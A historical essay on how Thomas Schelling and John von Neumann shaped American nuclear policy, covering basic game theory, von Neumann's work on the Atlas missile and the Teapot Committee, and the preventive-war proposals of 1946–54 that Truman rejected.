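# Thomas Schelling, John von Neumann and American Nuclear Policy: What the Strategists Changed

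## The bomb, the advisers and what counts as influence

Thomas Schelling (1921–2016), an American economist, and John von Neumann (1903–1957), a Hungarian-born mathematician, are the two theorists most often named in accounts of American thinking about nuclear war. Von Neumann helped to design the first atomic bombs, advised the government on missiles, and co-founded game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Schelling used game theory, rather loosely, to explain how a threat of nuclear war could work even though carrying it out would ruin both sides. Scholars disagree about how much either man changed what presidents and generals did. Schelling told a news conference in 2005 that his greatest influence had been in nuclear deterrence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Two Game Theorists Win the Nobel Prize for Economics*. The economist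 Alexander Field credited him with a strong effect on academics but only "limited influence" on policymakers. The political scientist Frank Zagare quotes this judgment in *Explaining the Long Peace* (2018) while attacking Field's larger argument.

### The nuclear setting, 1945–1957

After American aircraft bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, no other country had an atomic bomb until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. In November 1952 the United States set off the first full thermonuclear device, which drew on nuclear fusion and exploded with several hundred times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. The Soviet Union followed in August 1953 with a smaller weapon that took part of its energy from fusion. Bombers were still the only way to deliver these weapons between the two countries, and they needed hours to reach their targets. In August 1957 Soviet engineers flew an intercontinental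 missile, a type of weapon that can make the journey in about half an hour, and in October they used the same type of rocket to launch the satellite Sputnik.

The date of a piece of advice therefore matters. Anyone who proposed war with the Soviet Union in 1948 was proposing to attack a country that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. By 1958 the same proposal meant accepting hydrogen bombs on American or European cities.

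### Von Neumann and Schelling

Von Neumann grew up in a banking family in Budapest and published the central theorem of two-person games in 1928. He moved to the United States in the 1930s, joined the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and became a citizen in 1937. During the war he worked on the explosive lenses of the plutonium bomb, shaped blocks of explosive that squeeze its core evenly from all sides. In 1944 he and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, the founding book of game theory. He chaired the committee that pressed for an American intercontinental missile, and from March 1955 he sat on the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the country's nuclear programme. He died of cancer in February 1957, aged 53.

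Schelling came to strategy from foreign aid, having worked in Copenhagen and Paris on the Marshall Plan, the American programme for rebuilding Europe. According to his *Autobiography* (2006), he joined the White House foreign-policy staff in November 1950 and left for Yale in the autumn of 1953. He spent 1958–59 at RAND, a California research corporation funded largely by the Air Force, and then taught at Harvard. His main books on strategy are *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961, with Morton Halperin) and *Arms and Influence* (1966). He shared the Nobel prize in economics in 2005, and the prize committee admired how little mathematics he needed (Nobel Prize, *Popular information*, 2005). Schelling himself said he was no game theorist, "simply a user of game theory", according to The BayNet, a Maryland news site. He described himself to the historian David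 Atkinson as "a completely policy-oriented person", as Atkinson recalls in his tribute for Epicenter, *The Power of Restraint in the “Golden Age” of Arms Control*.

Schelling was seventeen years younger than von Neumann. He published his first essay on bargaining in 1956, when von Neumann was already mortally ill, and *The Strategy of Conflict* came out three years after von Neumann's death. They also worked on different problems. Around 1950 von Neumann was asking whether to strike before the Soviet Union had armed itself. Schelling wrote when it had hydrogen bombs and missiles, and he asked how two countries so armed could bargain without destroying each other. Readers still often take the two men for colleagues or for opponents in a single debate. Field, as Zagare reports him, describes Schelling as the most forceful opponent of von Neumann's wish to attack the Soviet Union first, but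 in print, at least, Schelling's opposition came after von Neumann had died.

Six other men recur in the story. Bernard Brodie, a historian of naval strategy who later joined RAND, edited *The Absolute Weapon* (1946), an early argument that the bomb's chief use was to prevent wars. Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematical logician at RAND, showed how easily a surprise attack could destroy American bombers on their bases. William Kaufmann, also of RAND, served seven secretaries of defense, starting with Robert McNamara in 1961, and wrote so many of their speeches and memoranda that he called himself a "ghost-writer", as Li (2016) recounts. Herman Kahn, a RAND physicist, wrote *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), which treated fighting and surviving a nuclear war as practical problems. Paul Nitze, more an official than a theorist, led the drafting of NSC-68, the 1950 paper that called for a large American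 rearmament. General Curtis LeMay commanded the Strategic Air Command, the Air Force's nuclear bombers, from 1948 to 1957 and later led the whole Air Force.

### Deterrence, prevention, preemption

Deterrence means preventing an action by threatening to punish an opponent who takes it. It works only if the opponent believes the threat, a condition strategists call credibility.

A first strike is an attack meant to destroy the other side's nuclear forces before it can use them. Targeting forces instead of cities is called counterforce. A second strike is retaliation with whatever forces survive. The historian Francis Gavin, in *Beyond Deterrence*, describes second-strike survivability as the ability to do unacceptable damage even after absorbing a first strike. Once both sides have it, neither gains by striking first, a condition strategists call strategic stability.

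Writers on the period often confuse preventive war with preemption, two different reasons for striking first. In June 1961 the Department of Defense defined both. Preventive war was war begun in the belief that conflict, "while not imminent, is inevitable", and that delay would carry greater risk. A preemptive attack required "incontrovertible evidence that an enemy attack is imminent". A government that would never start a war based on a forecast about years to come might still preempt based on intelligence about the next hours or days. Zagare, like many others, writes "preemptive" for the attack von Neumann favoured. By the Pentagon's definition it was preventive, since von Neumann was not claiming that Soviet bombers were about to take off.

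### Two games

The games von Neumann analysed in 1928 were zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player wins, the other loses. Suppose two people each show a coin, and the first takes both coins if they match while the second takes both if they differ. Whatever the other does, either player can avoid losing on average by choosing heads or tails at random with equal probability. Von Neumann proved that every two-person zero-sum game with a finite number of strategies has a similar solution, in which one player can guarantee himself a certain average payoff and the other can prevent him from averaging more.

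Nuclear rivals do not fit that model well, because both would rather avoid a war that kills them. Schelling called such situations, in which interests partly conflict and partly coincide, mixed-motive games. According to the Nobel Prize committee, he thought one could make considerable progress just by drawing a diagram of each side's choices and working through the outcomes. Two such diagrams appear often in writing about the Cold War. In each, two states choose between waiting and attacking. The numbers are ranks, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with State A's rank first.

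The prisoner's dilemma:

| | State B waits | State B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **State A waits** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **State A attacks** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by attacking whether B waits (4 against 3) or attacks (2 against 1). The same is true for B, so attacking is a dominant strategy for both, meaning that it is best whatever the other player does. Both attack and get 2, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get by both waiting. The game is therefore not zero-sum, because in a zero-sum game two players never both prefer the same outcome to another.

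The outcome 2, 2 is a Nash equilibrium, a concept the mathematician John Nash defined in 1950. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing his own choice while the other's stays the same, but the result can still be bad for both.

Chicken takes its name from the contest in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses:

| | State B waits | State B attacks |
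|---|---|---|
| **State A waits** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **State A attacks** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Chicken swaps the two lowest-ranked outcomes of the prisoner's dilemma, so the worst outcome is war rather than waiting while the other side attacks. As a result, neither player has a dominant strategy. A should attack if B will wait (4 against 3) and wait if B will attack (2 against 1). Chicken has two Nash equilibria in which neither player randomizes, one where A wins and one where B wins, and each player wants to convince the other that he will not swerve. Zagare shows that a player who moves first in Chicken, in full view of the other, attacks and wins because the second player's best reply is to give way. Moving first gains nothing in the prisoner's dilemma, where the best reply to an attack is another attack.

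Chicken has a third equilibrium, in which both players choose at random. If one treats the ranks as exact measures of value, each side attacks half the time and war breaks out one time in four. If war becomes much worse for B, with a value of −9 instead of 1, B still attacks half the time, but A now waits eleven times out of twelve. Zagare, following the political scientist Barry O'Neill, regards that result as useless for guidance, because one would expect the side with more to lose to back down.

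The analyst assigns the ranks. No theorem can establish whether an American president in 1950 or 1961 thought surrender was worse than nuclear war, because that is a fact about the president. Both tables also leave out retaliation, since each side chooses only once, without knowing the other's choice. This is a serious gap when people use the tables to explain deterrence, which depends on the possibility of retaliation.

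### Judging an adviser's influence

Saying that a strategist "influenced" nuclear policy can mean three things, each of which needs its own evidence: that the people who made the decision read or heard the advice (access), that the policy they then adopted contained it (adoption), or that the policy would have been different without the adviser (difference).

Access is the easiest to establish. Schelling and Halperin drafted *Strategy and Arms Control* in the autumn of 1960 and tried out its chapters on a joint Harvard–MIT seminar. Those attending included McGeorge Bundy, who became President Kennedy's national security adviser, and Walt Rostow, Henry Rowen and others who soon held posts under Kennedy. Officials in the new administration had the book within two weeks of the inauguration. Atkinson, writing in Epicenter, concludes that one can rarely trace the influence of academic research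 on a president's staff so directly. He has shown access on rather good evidence, though the figure of two weeks rests on Schelling's memory in a 2005 interview. The seminar also makes it harder to tell who influenced whom, because the men who argued over the chapters before publication may have put some of their own ideas into them.

It is harder to show that a government adopted a strategist's idea, because a government has several policies at once. Its speeches, budgets, treaty positions and war plans can differ, so an idea may appear in a speech but not in the war plan. Gavin insists that the history of nuclear thought is not the history of nuclear policy. American leaders pursued arms control, as the theorists recommended, but in the same years they bought counterforce weapons well beyond what strategic stability required. He adds that scholars have often used theories about what governments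 should do to explain what governments did.

Some influence may leave no such trace. According to *The Scientific Strategists Follow the Economists to an Intellectual Dead End*, a chapter on academic advisers, social science influenced the mental maps that presidents and senior officials carried into confrontations more than it influenced doctrine or operational plans. That is plausible but very hard to check, because a president who handles a crisis cautiously may have absorbed a theory of escalation or may simply be afraid of a nuclear war.

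Difference is the hardest of the three to show because we would need to know what would have happened without the adviser. Any large nuclear decision had many causes, including Soviet actions, money, rivalry between the Air Force and the Navy, the demands of allies, and the president's temperament. Without any one adviser, most of these causes would remain, and other advisers may have been urging the same thing. Gavin adds that governments guard nuclear decisions more closely than almost any others, and that deterrence succeeds when something doesn't happen, so even the result the adviser supposedly helped produce can't be observed.

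When a phrase from a RAND paper turns up in a policy document, writers tend to infer that the paper caused the wording. Historians of ideas have long known that this kind of inference is unreliable. Carvalho (2023), in *Sur l'influence en histoire des idées*, retells an early twentieth-century quarrel about the French Declaration of the Rights of Man of 1789. The German jurist Georg Jellinek compared its clauses with American bills of rights and declared it essentially American. The French political scientist Émile Boutmy compared it with the French philosophers, Rousseau above all, and credited them with a large share of it. Both found real similarities, but later researchers treat the text as a compromise among many sources, which comparing clauses could never have established.

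The historian Quentin Skinner proposed a stricter test in 1969, which Carvalho summarises. To claim that A influenced B, one must know that B studied A, that their doctrines really are alike, that B could not have found the doctrine in anyone else, and that B was unlikely to have arrived at it alone. Skinner doubted that anyone could ever meet the last condition. Hyrkkänen (1983), in *Vaikuteanalyysi ja sen vaihtoehdot aatehistoriallisessa tutkimuksessa*, called intellectual influence "practically impossible to prove".

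American nuclear strategists usually fail Skinner's second condition, because they read each other's drafts and worked in the same few buildings. In 1959 Brodie wrote that, for the sake of deterrence, "the enemy must expect us to be vindictive and irrational if he attacks us". Seven years later Schelling wrote that it does not always help a government to seem fully rational. The same idea in an official paper of the late 1960s might have come from either man, from Kahn, or from an official who had played poker. Shared vocabulary is even weaker evidence. Szalai finds the civilian strategists' jargon still prominent in American defence language, where people use it with no particular author in mind. An official can also pick up a strategist's phrase to defend a decision already made. And where Kaufmann drafted a secretary's speech, the perfect match between adviser and text shows only that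 he wrote it.

Proof of influence is sometimes possible. Carvalho's example is Catherine II of Russia, whose *Instruction* of 1767 for a new code of laws took at least 245 of its 526 articles from Montesquieu. She had been reading him since 1754 and admitted in a letter that she had pillaged him. This shows only where her text came from. The commission she had summoned broke up without producing a code, so her borrowing made little difference to Russian law. For an American strategist, the nearest thing to proof of having changed policy would be dated records showing that a president or secretary leaned one way, received the advice, and then took a different course that nobody else had been urging.

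## John von Neumann's work on weapons and missiles, 1943–1957

Von Neumann advised the American armed forces for most of his last twenty years, nearly always on technical questions. He was doing ballistics calculations for the Army and Navy by the early 1940s. In 1943 he became a consultant to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the atomic bombs.

### From implosion to the Atomic Energy Commission

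In the spring of 1943, the physicist Seth Neddermeyer proposed implosion, the squeezing method later used in the plutonium bomb. Most of his colleagues doubted they could make the squeeze even enough. Von Neumann, who knew the mathematics of shock waves, argued that autumn that a faster implosion would compress the plutonium itself, so that a bomb would need less of it. His argument helped to turn a side project into a serious one. In 1944 measurements showed that the rival design, in which a gun fires one piece of plutonium into another, would not work, and the laboratory had to rely on implosion. In *Passing of a Great Mind*, an obituary in Life magazine, Blair (1957) wrongly called von Neumann "the principal discoverer of the implosion method", although the idea was Neddermeyer's. Blair also wrote that von Neumann saved a year or more, which is possible but unprovable.

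In the spring of 1945 von Neumann sat on the Target Committee, a group of officers and scientists that recommended which Japanese cities to bomb. He handled the physics of the blast, including the height at which a bomb should explode to do the most damage. When the committee met at Los Alamos on 10 and 11 May, it put Kyoto first, ahead of Hiroshima, Yokohama and the arsenal at Kokura. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, removed Kyoto from the list.

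Von Neumann favoured building the hydrogen bomb. According to Blair, he said in late 1949 that the only question was "when do we start calculating?" On 31 January 1950 President Truman decided to go ahead with it. Von Neumann went to Los Alamos and worked out which electronic computers should do which calculations. Computer calculations that year helped to show that the physicist Edward Teller's first design would fail. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a workable one in 1951.

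From the late 1940s von Neumann was also a paid consultant to RAND. Its mathematicians used his game theory, mostly on small tactical problems such as when a fighter should open fire on a bomber. RAND also wanted his help with other problems. Blair tells a story in which RAND's scientists asked von Neumann to invent a new computer for a problem that existing machines could not handle. He listened for two hours, then solved the problem on a pad.

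In April 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission held a hearing on whether J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, should keep his security clearance. Von Neumann testified in Oppenheimer's favour on 27 April, although the two had disagreed about the hydrogen bomb. Polenberg (2002) prints the testimony in *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, an edition of the transcript, so Gainor (2011) is mistaken in writing, in *The United States Air Force and the Emergence of the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile*, that von Neumann refused to take part. His support for Oppenheimer did not prevent his own appointment to the Commission, which the White House announced on 23 October, according to Physics Today's *Atomic Energy Commission* (1954). The following March a Senate group discussed that support and then approved him unanimously, The New York Times reported in *Dr. von Neumann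 Backed for A.E.C.* (1955).

Von Neumann had little time to make a mark as a commissioner. Doctors found cancer within months, and in April 1956 he entered hospital for good. In November 1955 he and three other commissioners replied jointly to their colleague Thomas Murray, who had spoken publicly about secrecy. They said that the Commission had been steadily declassifying non-military information (Strauss, Libby and colleagues, 1955, *Statement by Commissioners Strauss, Libby, von Neumann and Vance*). Blair reports that the Air Force and the senators had let von Neumann join the Commission only if he went on chairing the Air Force's ballistic missile committee, so they evidently thought the missile work mattered at least as much as his work as a commissioner.

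### Why a lighter warhead changed the missile

The Air Force had been paying for studies of an intercontinental missile on and off since 1946. In January 1951 it gave the aircraft company Convair a contract for the project that became Atlas. According to the official Air Force historian, Neufeld (1990), the missile was to carry an 8,000-pound atomic warhead 5,000 nautical miles and land within 1,500 feet of its target. No guidance system of the time could achieve that accuracy, about one part in twenty thousand. The Air Force spent far more on Snark and Navaho, two winged missiles that flew more like pilotless aircraft. Bair (2003), in *An Examination of Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Development Within the United States*, puts spending between 1951 and 1954 at $26.2 million for Atlas, $226 million for Snark and $248 million for Navaho.

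The hydrogen bomb eased both requirements. The test device of November 1952 weighed 82 tons and could not have flown, but designs using solid fusion fuel were expected to be far lighter. In March 1953 von Neumann and Teller told the Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board that by 1960 a bomb weighing less than a ton could explode with the force of a million tons of TNT (one megaton). That was about fifty times the power of the fission warhead first planned for Atlas, as Gainor recounts.

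The distance at which a bomb's blast does a given amount of damage grows with the cube root of its power, so a bomb 50 times as powerful does the same damage about 3.7 times as far away. A bomb with the power of 20,000 tons of TNT, burst at the best height, wrecks ordinary houses out to a little over a mile, and a one-megaton bomb does so out to a little over four. A missile carrying the larger bomb could miss the centre of a city by three miles and still destroy it. A buried command post would survive such a miss, so the relaxed accuracy standard suited a weapon for use against cities and other large, soft targets.

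The lighter warhead also made a smaller rocket possible, because each pound a rocket carries requires a certain amount of fuel to reach the speed needed to travel 5,000 miles. General Bernard Schriever, who came to run the missile programme, later told Congress that a missile built to the 1951 requirements would have weighed a million pounds and needed seven engines. The Atlas that flew weighed a quarter of that and had three engines.

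Official requirements loosened in steps:

| Date | Source of the figures | Warhead weight | Permitted miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1951 | Air Force contract with Convair | 8,000 lb | 1,500 ft |
| December 1952 | Advisory committee under Clark Millikan | 3,000 lb | 1 mile |
| February 1954 | Von Neumann's committee | 1,500 lb | 2–3 nautical miles |

The December 1952 figures came from a panel of the Scientific Advisory Board under Clark Millikan, an aeronautics professor at the California Institute of Technology. The panel met weeks after the first thermonuclear test and referred vaguely to "anticipated developments in atomic warheads". Von Neumann was not a member. The military had therefore begun to see the connection between the new bombs and the missile before he became the missile's best-known advocate.

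Another obstacle was that a warhead falling back into the atmosphere got hot enough to melt the slender nose cones engineers had been testing. In the summer of 1952 H. Julian Allen, an engineer at a government aeronautics laboratory in California, worked out that a blunt nose would push a shock wave ahead of it and leave much of the heat in the air. Gainor thinks historians have given Allen too little credit.

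### The Teapot Committee

Schriever heard von Neumann and Teller speak in March 1953 and went to Princeton in May to make sure he had understood them. Twelve days later Trevor Gardner made the same trip. Gardner, a 37-year-old engineer and businessman, was the Air Force secretary's new special assistant for research and development, and already wanted a faster missile programme. In October, a panel on nuclear weapons chaired by von Neumann confirmed the forecast of a lightweight bomb.

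By then Gardner had come to think that a growing communist threat outweighed the administration's wish to save money. According to Neufeld, Gardner's reasons were the Korean War, intelligence reports of a Soviet lead in long-range missiles, and the Soviet thermonuclear test of August 1953. But in October 1953 the Air Staff, the Air Force headquarters in Washington, approved a slow, step-by-step plan for Atlas and gave the project a fairly low priority. It also wanted the Scientific Advisory Board to carry out any new review.

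Gardner instead got an independent committee, officially named the Strategic Missiles Evaluation Committee and code-named Teapot. Von Neumann chaired its eleven members, among them Millikan, the chemist George Kistiakowsky, and Simon Ramo and Dean Wooldridge, two engineers who had just started their own company. Bair says that Gardner "stacked" the committee with people who already favoured ballistic missiles. Gardner himself recalled hoping that the members could sway sceptical officers, so he wanted their endorsement at least as much as an answer.

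The members divided the work. Millikan's group examined Snark, a group under the industrialist Pat Hyland examined Navaho, and von Neumann's group examined Atlas. Hyland remembered that von Neumann summed up in a "masterly fashion" and persuaded the others that Atlas had the best chance of success.

The committee reported to Gardner on 10 February 1954. It concluded that the new warheads allowed the figures in the last row of the table, and that the United States could have an operational missile within six to eight years. It praised Convair's engineering but did not want the company in charge, and proposed a new agency to manage the whole project and draw up a new development plan within a year. It recommended continuing Snark in a simpler form and Navaho mainly for its rocket engine, which Atlas could use. The National Park Service's *The American ICBM Program* quotes the timetable's condition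 that the project have "exceptional talents, adequate funds and new management techniques".

The committee had very little evidence about Soviet missiles. Its first draft reflected von Neumann's strong views and took a more alarming line, which the other members insisted on softening. The final text called the intelligence "insufficient" for a positive estimate and said only that a Soviet lead "certainly cannot be ruled out". Von Neumann then attached a personal statement of his "grave concern". The episode is a small sign of the limits of his authority, since his colleagues accepted his views on warheads and rockets but not on Soviet intentions.

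Gardner drew up a plan to spend $1.5 billion over five years, and the Air Force's senior commanders accepted it in March, partly because they feared losing long-range missiles to the Army. On 19 March Harold Talbott, the secretary of the Air Force, ordered the chief of staff to go ahead. On 14 May the Air Force gave Atlas its highest development priority. That summer Schriever opened a new office, the Western Development Division, in a disused parochial school outside Los Angeles, and Ramo and Wooldridge's company took charge of technical direction.

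The missile was still only an Air Force priority. In February 1955 a panel under James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, urged the National Security Council to make it "a nationally supported effort of highest priority", as quoted by the Air Force Historical Foundation. Gardner, Schriever and von Neumann briefed President Eisenhower and the Council on 28 July. In September the Council called for an operational missile "at the earliest possible date".

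Funding did not fully match that order. In 1956 Donald Quarles, Talbott's successor, made Schriever cut forty Atlas missiles from his plans, and in the summer of 1957 Eisenhower approved further cuts across the missile programme. The administration reversed the cuts that autumn in response to Sputnik. Atlas was first launched in June 1957, and the first missiles went on alert in September 1959, about five and a half years after the report.

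### How much depended on von Neumann

Several people reached the same conclusion at about the same time. Bruno Augenstein, a physicist at RAND, dated his study 8 February 1954, two days before the Teapot report. He too wanted a 1,500-pound warhead and a looser accuracy requirement, found no technical obstacle to success, and thought a valuable missile force possible before 1960. Augenstein had finished his work in November 1953 and briefed the committee on it in December, so RAND and the committee were not fully independent judges, although the National Park Service treats them as such. If anything, this weakens the case for von Neumann, because his committee had a worked-out RAND proposal two months before it reported.

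Gainor argues that technology drove the decision. Until 1952 no one could build a missile accurate enough to be useful with a fission warhead, but the thermonuclear tests made a useful missile feasible. Schriever took the same view. "We were energized by technology and not by intelligence data," he wrote after Sputnik (Schriever (1958), in *The Air Force's Ballistic Missile Program*). In 1958 he had reason to explain why the Air Force had not started sooner, but he had told a Senate subcommittee much the same in 1956, before Sputnik.

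The Soviet Union offers a rough comparison, because it decided to build an intercontinental missile without von Neumann. Its government approved the R-7 in May 1954, two months after Talbott's order. Soviet designers expected a much heavier warhead and planned a bigger rocket to carry it.

Edmund Beard, in a 1970s history of the programme, called the thermonuclear explanation a "false issue". He held that lighter fission warheads had been in prospect since 1948, that the Air Staff had resisted missiles because it was attached to bombers, and that the real change was the arrival of Eisenhower's appointees. Gainor seems right to answer that Beard overlooked the hydrogen bomb's enormous power, which made poor accuracy tolerable. But Beard's point about resistance still holds, because the Air Staff chose its slow plan for Atlas eleven months after the first thermonuclear explosion, so the new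 technology alone had not been enough to change its position.

Von Neumann's standing could matter for two reasons. First, nobody had yet built the light megaton bomb in 1953, so officials had to plan a billion-dollar weapon around a forecast, and few people in the country could make one that a general would believe. Second, the doubters included scientists as well as bomber pilots, and an eminent scientist was the natural person to answer them. Schwiebert (1964), in *USAF's Ballistic Missiles*, says that as late as 1950 a general who asked a panel of the Scientific Advisory Board for a stronger missile programme was "laughed out of the room" by its members. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military science during the war, had cast doubt on intercontinental missiles in a 1949 book. Even Gainor, who puts technology first, gives von Neumann a "crucial role" in winning over the Air Force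 and the government.

Of the three tests of influence set out earlier, von Neumann certainly meets access and almost certainly meets adoption, because the 1,500-pound warhead, the new management agency and the faster timetable all appeared in the committee's report before they appeared in the programme. The case that he made a difference is weaker. Teller made the same forecast at the same meeting, Augenstein had the same plan, and Gardner wanted the missile before he met von Neumann. On 1 March 1954, before Talbott signed his order, an American test in the Pacific showed that a solid-fuelled hydrogen bomb worked, with nearly three times the expected force. After that test, the forecast would not have needed a famous scientist's support. The most likely effect of von Neumann's standing was to bring the decision forward, perhaps by some months. His standing may also have helped protect the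 unusual management scheme from the Air Staff and from the aircraft companies, which lobbied hard against it.

Very little of this work used game theory. Implosion required analysis of shock waves, the hydrogen bomb required computer calculations, and the Target Committee needed blast estimates. The Teapot Committee based its case on warhead yields, rocket weights, guidance errors and limited intelligence. A game theorist might have asked whether an American crash programme would lead the Soviet Union to speed up its own, and whether both countries would then be worse off. The committee treated the Soviet programme as a head start that the United States had to match, whatever the Soviet Union did next.

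### His statements about war with the Soviet Union

Von Neumann is better known today for a remark about bombing the Soviet Union than for his committee work. "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" he is supposed to have asked, adding that if someone proposed five o'clock, he would propose one o'clock. Writers often date the article that printed the remark to 1950. American Heritage, for example, says in a notice of William Poundstone's book *Prisoner's Dilemma* that Life magazine quoted him that year.

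The Life article is Blair's obituary of von Neumann, published on 25 February 1957, seventeen days after his death. It dates the remark to 1950 but names no listener or occasion, and von Neumann could no longer confirm or deny it. Blair had plainly talked to people who knew von Neumann well, including his wife. But he also got the origin of implosion wrong, gave von Neumann's age as 54 when he was 53, and liked memorable quotations. The quotation is probably a fair report of how von Neumann talked among friends, but it is second-hand and may have become more striking in the retelling.

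Blair also explained the reasoning behind the remark. He wrote that after the war von Neumann wanted the United States to build more powerful atomic weapons at once and use them before the Soviet Union had any. Von Neumann thought that the world had become too small for independent nations, so world government was bound to come, but that it could not come while Soviet communism ruled so much of the globe. This argument rests on geography and politics, and whether game theory leads to the same conclusion is a separate question. The case for striking before the Soviet Union had atomic weapons no longer applied after the first Soviet test in 1949. Anyone who wanted to bomb in 1950 needed a new argument, presumably that the Soviet stockpile was still tiny, and Blair did not give one.

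Von Neumann's own writing is more guarded. In November 1951 he told Lewis Strauss, a friend and former member of the Atomic Energy Commission, that the conflict with the Soviet Union would very probably end in total war, and that the United States should therefore arm as fast as it could. He accepted in the same letter that each side's preparations for war provoke the other's. The letter argues for rapid armament but doesn't show that he wanted to start a war. Biographers also quote him as telling a Senate committee that he was violently anti-communist and much more militaristic than most people, and the senators still approved him.

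Von Neumann (1955) made his fullest public statement in *Can we survive technology?*, published in Fortune magazine in June 1955, when he was already a commissioner. He argued that weapons had outgrown the countries that owned them, and that existing nations would soon be as unstable in war as a country the size of Manhattan would have been against the weapons of 1900. The United States and the Soviet Union had such destructive power that he saw "little chance of a purely passive equilibrium". He thought such conditions would have led to war in any earlier century, but that it would be "presumptuous" to say firmly whether they would do so before 1980.

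That is much less certain than the letter of 1951, and he did not propose an attack. A member of the Atomic Energy Commission could hardly have proposed one in a business magazine, so we cannot tell from the essay what he thought in private. But the situation had also changed, because the Soviet Union now had thermonuclear weapons of its own. Later in the essay he asked what safeguard remained, and could offer only day-to-day or year-to-year improvisation, in "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". The online post *John von Neumann on how to safely progress with technology* reprints the passage.

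## Preventive war: who urged it, whether game theory supported it, and why presidents refused

Many Americans in senior positions shared von Neumann's view. Between 1946 and 1954, generals, scientists, journalists and a serving secretary of the Navy proposed that the United States attack the Soviet Union, or threaten to, before it could build up an atomic arsenal. Truman and Eisenhower rejected them all. In *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn't Occur*, the economist Field (2014) lists about a dozen such people and committees, drawing mostly on the historians Marc Trachtenberg and David Rosenberg. Field also argues that game theory, applied consistently, supports von Neumann's advice, but Zagare disputes nearly every step of that argument.

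### The advocates

General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote one of the earliest proposals for preventive war in a 1946 memorandum. "If we were ruthlessly realistic", he wrote, the United States would not let any country outside a firm alliance make or possess atomic weapons, and would destroy such a country's capacity to make them "before it had progressed far enough to threaten us". Groves described what a ruthless government would do, but did not recommend it outright. In 1947 a board evaluating the atomic tests at Bikini for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wanted Congress to redefine "acts of aggression" to include "the readying of atomic weapons against us". A president could then have justified bombing a country that was preparing such weapons as self-defence.

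Others wanted to begin with an ultimatum. William Laurence, the New York Times science reporter who had watched the bombing of Nagasaki from the air, proposed in 1948 telling the Soviet Union to shut down its atomic plants or face all-out nuclear war. Winston Churchill wanted to threaten the same plants unless the Soviet army left East Germany. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell, later a leader of the campaign for nuclear disarmament, said in London on 20 November 1948, according to press reports, that there were three possibilities if Soviet policy did not change. The West could fight before the Soviet Union had atomic bombs and win quickly, fight afterwards and win with frightful losses, or submit. Russell complained that the newspapers had made him sound keener on war than he was, but in 1959 he told a BBC interviewer that he had favoured threatening war. A government that issues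 such an ultimatum must be ready to attack if the answer is no, so these proposals were closer to preventive war than their proponents sometimes suggested.

Francis Matthews, the secretary of the Navy, was the most senior official to call publicly for preventive war. In August 1950, two months into the Korean War, he said in a speech in Boston that the United States should become the first "aggressor for peace". Days later General Orvil Anderson, the head of the Air War College, told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites within a week if ordered to. The Air Force suspended him.

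At RAND, the most forceful advocate of preventive war was John Williams, who ran the mathematics division. He knew game theory well, and in 1954 he published *The Compleat Strategyst*, an introduction to it for general readers. Field quotes none of his arguments for war, so it is unclear whether he used game theory in them.

Proposals for preventive war continued under Eisenhower. In the spring of 1953 a committee under General James Doolittle recommended giving the Soviet Union two years to come to terms or risk global nuclear war. An Air Force study that August made a similar argument. In May 1954 the Advanced Study Group of the Joint Chiefs recommended that the country consider "deliberately precipitating war with the Soviet Union in the near future". General Matthew Ridgway, the Army's chief of staff, objected that such a war would violate the principles on which the United States was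 founded.

Most voters opposed preventive war. In July 1950 only 15 per cent of Americans wanted to declare war on Russia at once. In September 1954 the polling firm Gallup asked whether the country should go to war "while we still have the advantage" in atomic and hydrogen weapons, and 13 per cent agreed. Trachtenberg calls the idea "widespread", but nobody polled generals or RAND analysts, so the word can only mean that the idea came up often and reached the president.

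Some entries on Field's list are also weaker than others. It includes George Kennan, the diplomat who devised the policy of containing Soviet power, although he only mused that a war the Soviet Union stumbled into early might be the best solution for the United States. It also includes the physicist Leo Szilard, but gives no date or quotation for him. In an interview with Thomas (2026) in *Q&A*, the historian Alex Wellerstein warned that writers keep citing the pioneering nuclear histories of the 1980s and 1990s without checking the documents behind them. Field's list comes from such works. The cases with a date and a quoted text, such as Groves, Matthews and the Advanced Study Group, are the firmest, and they are enough to show that von Neumann was not an eccentric.

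### Truman's refusal

Truman answered Matthews and Anderson in a broadcast on 1 September 1950, calling preventive war "the weapon of dictators". In April his officials had already examined the idea in *NSC 68*, the National Security Council rearmament paper whose drafting Nitze led. *NSC 68* listed four possible courses: continuing existing policy, withdrawing into the Western Hemisphere, going to war, and rearming quickly, which it recommended.

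Supporters of preventive war held that the Soviet Union was already at war with the free world in all but name, and that free countries might never mobilise properly without the shock of a real war. NSC 68 called this "a powerful argument in the light of history". Its main military objection was that even after a heavy atomic attack by American bombers, the Soviet government would probably not surrender, and its army could still occupy most or all of Eurasia. The long war that followed would destroy the free institutions of Western Europe, which the United States was trying to protect.

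The drafters also gave moral and political reasons. They wrote that responsibility for a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive" for Americans. They expected many people, especially in Western Europe, to doubt that the war was just, which would make it hard for the United States to build a stable international order afterward. They called these considerations "no less weighty because they are imponderable". In the Pentagon's later terms, they rejected preventive war and permitted only preemption, an attack that answered a blow "on its way or about to be delivered".

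Wellerstein (2025), in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, gives a more personal explanation for Truman's restraint, arguing that after Nagasaki he associated the bomb with the slaughter of civilians. He calls Truman "possibly the most anti-nuclear American president of the twentieth century". In his account, Truman believed before Hiroshima that the target was a military base, and did not expect a second bomb three days later. The day after Nagasaki, Truman ordered the atomic bombing to stop and reserved the decision on any further use for himself.

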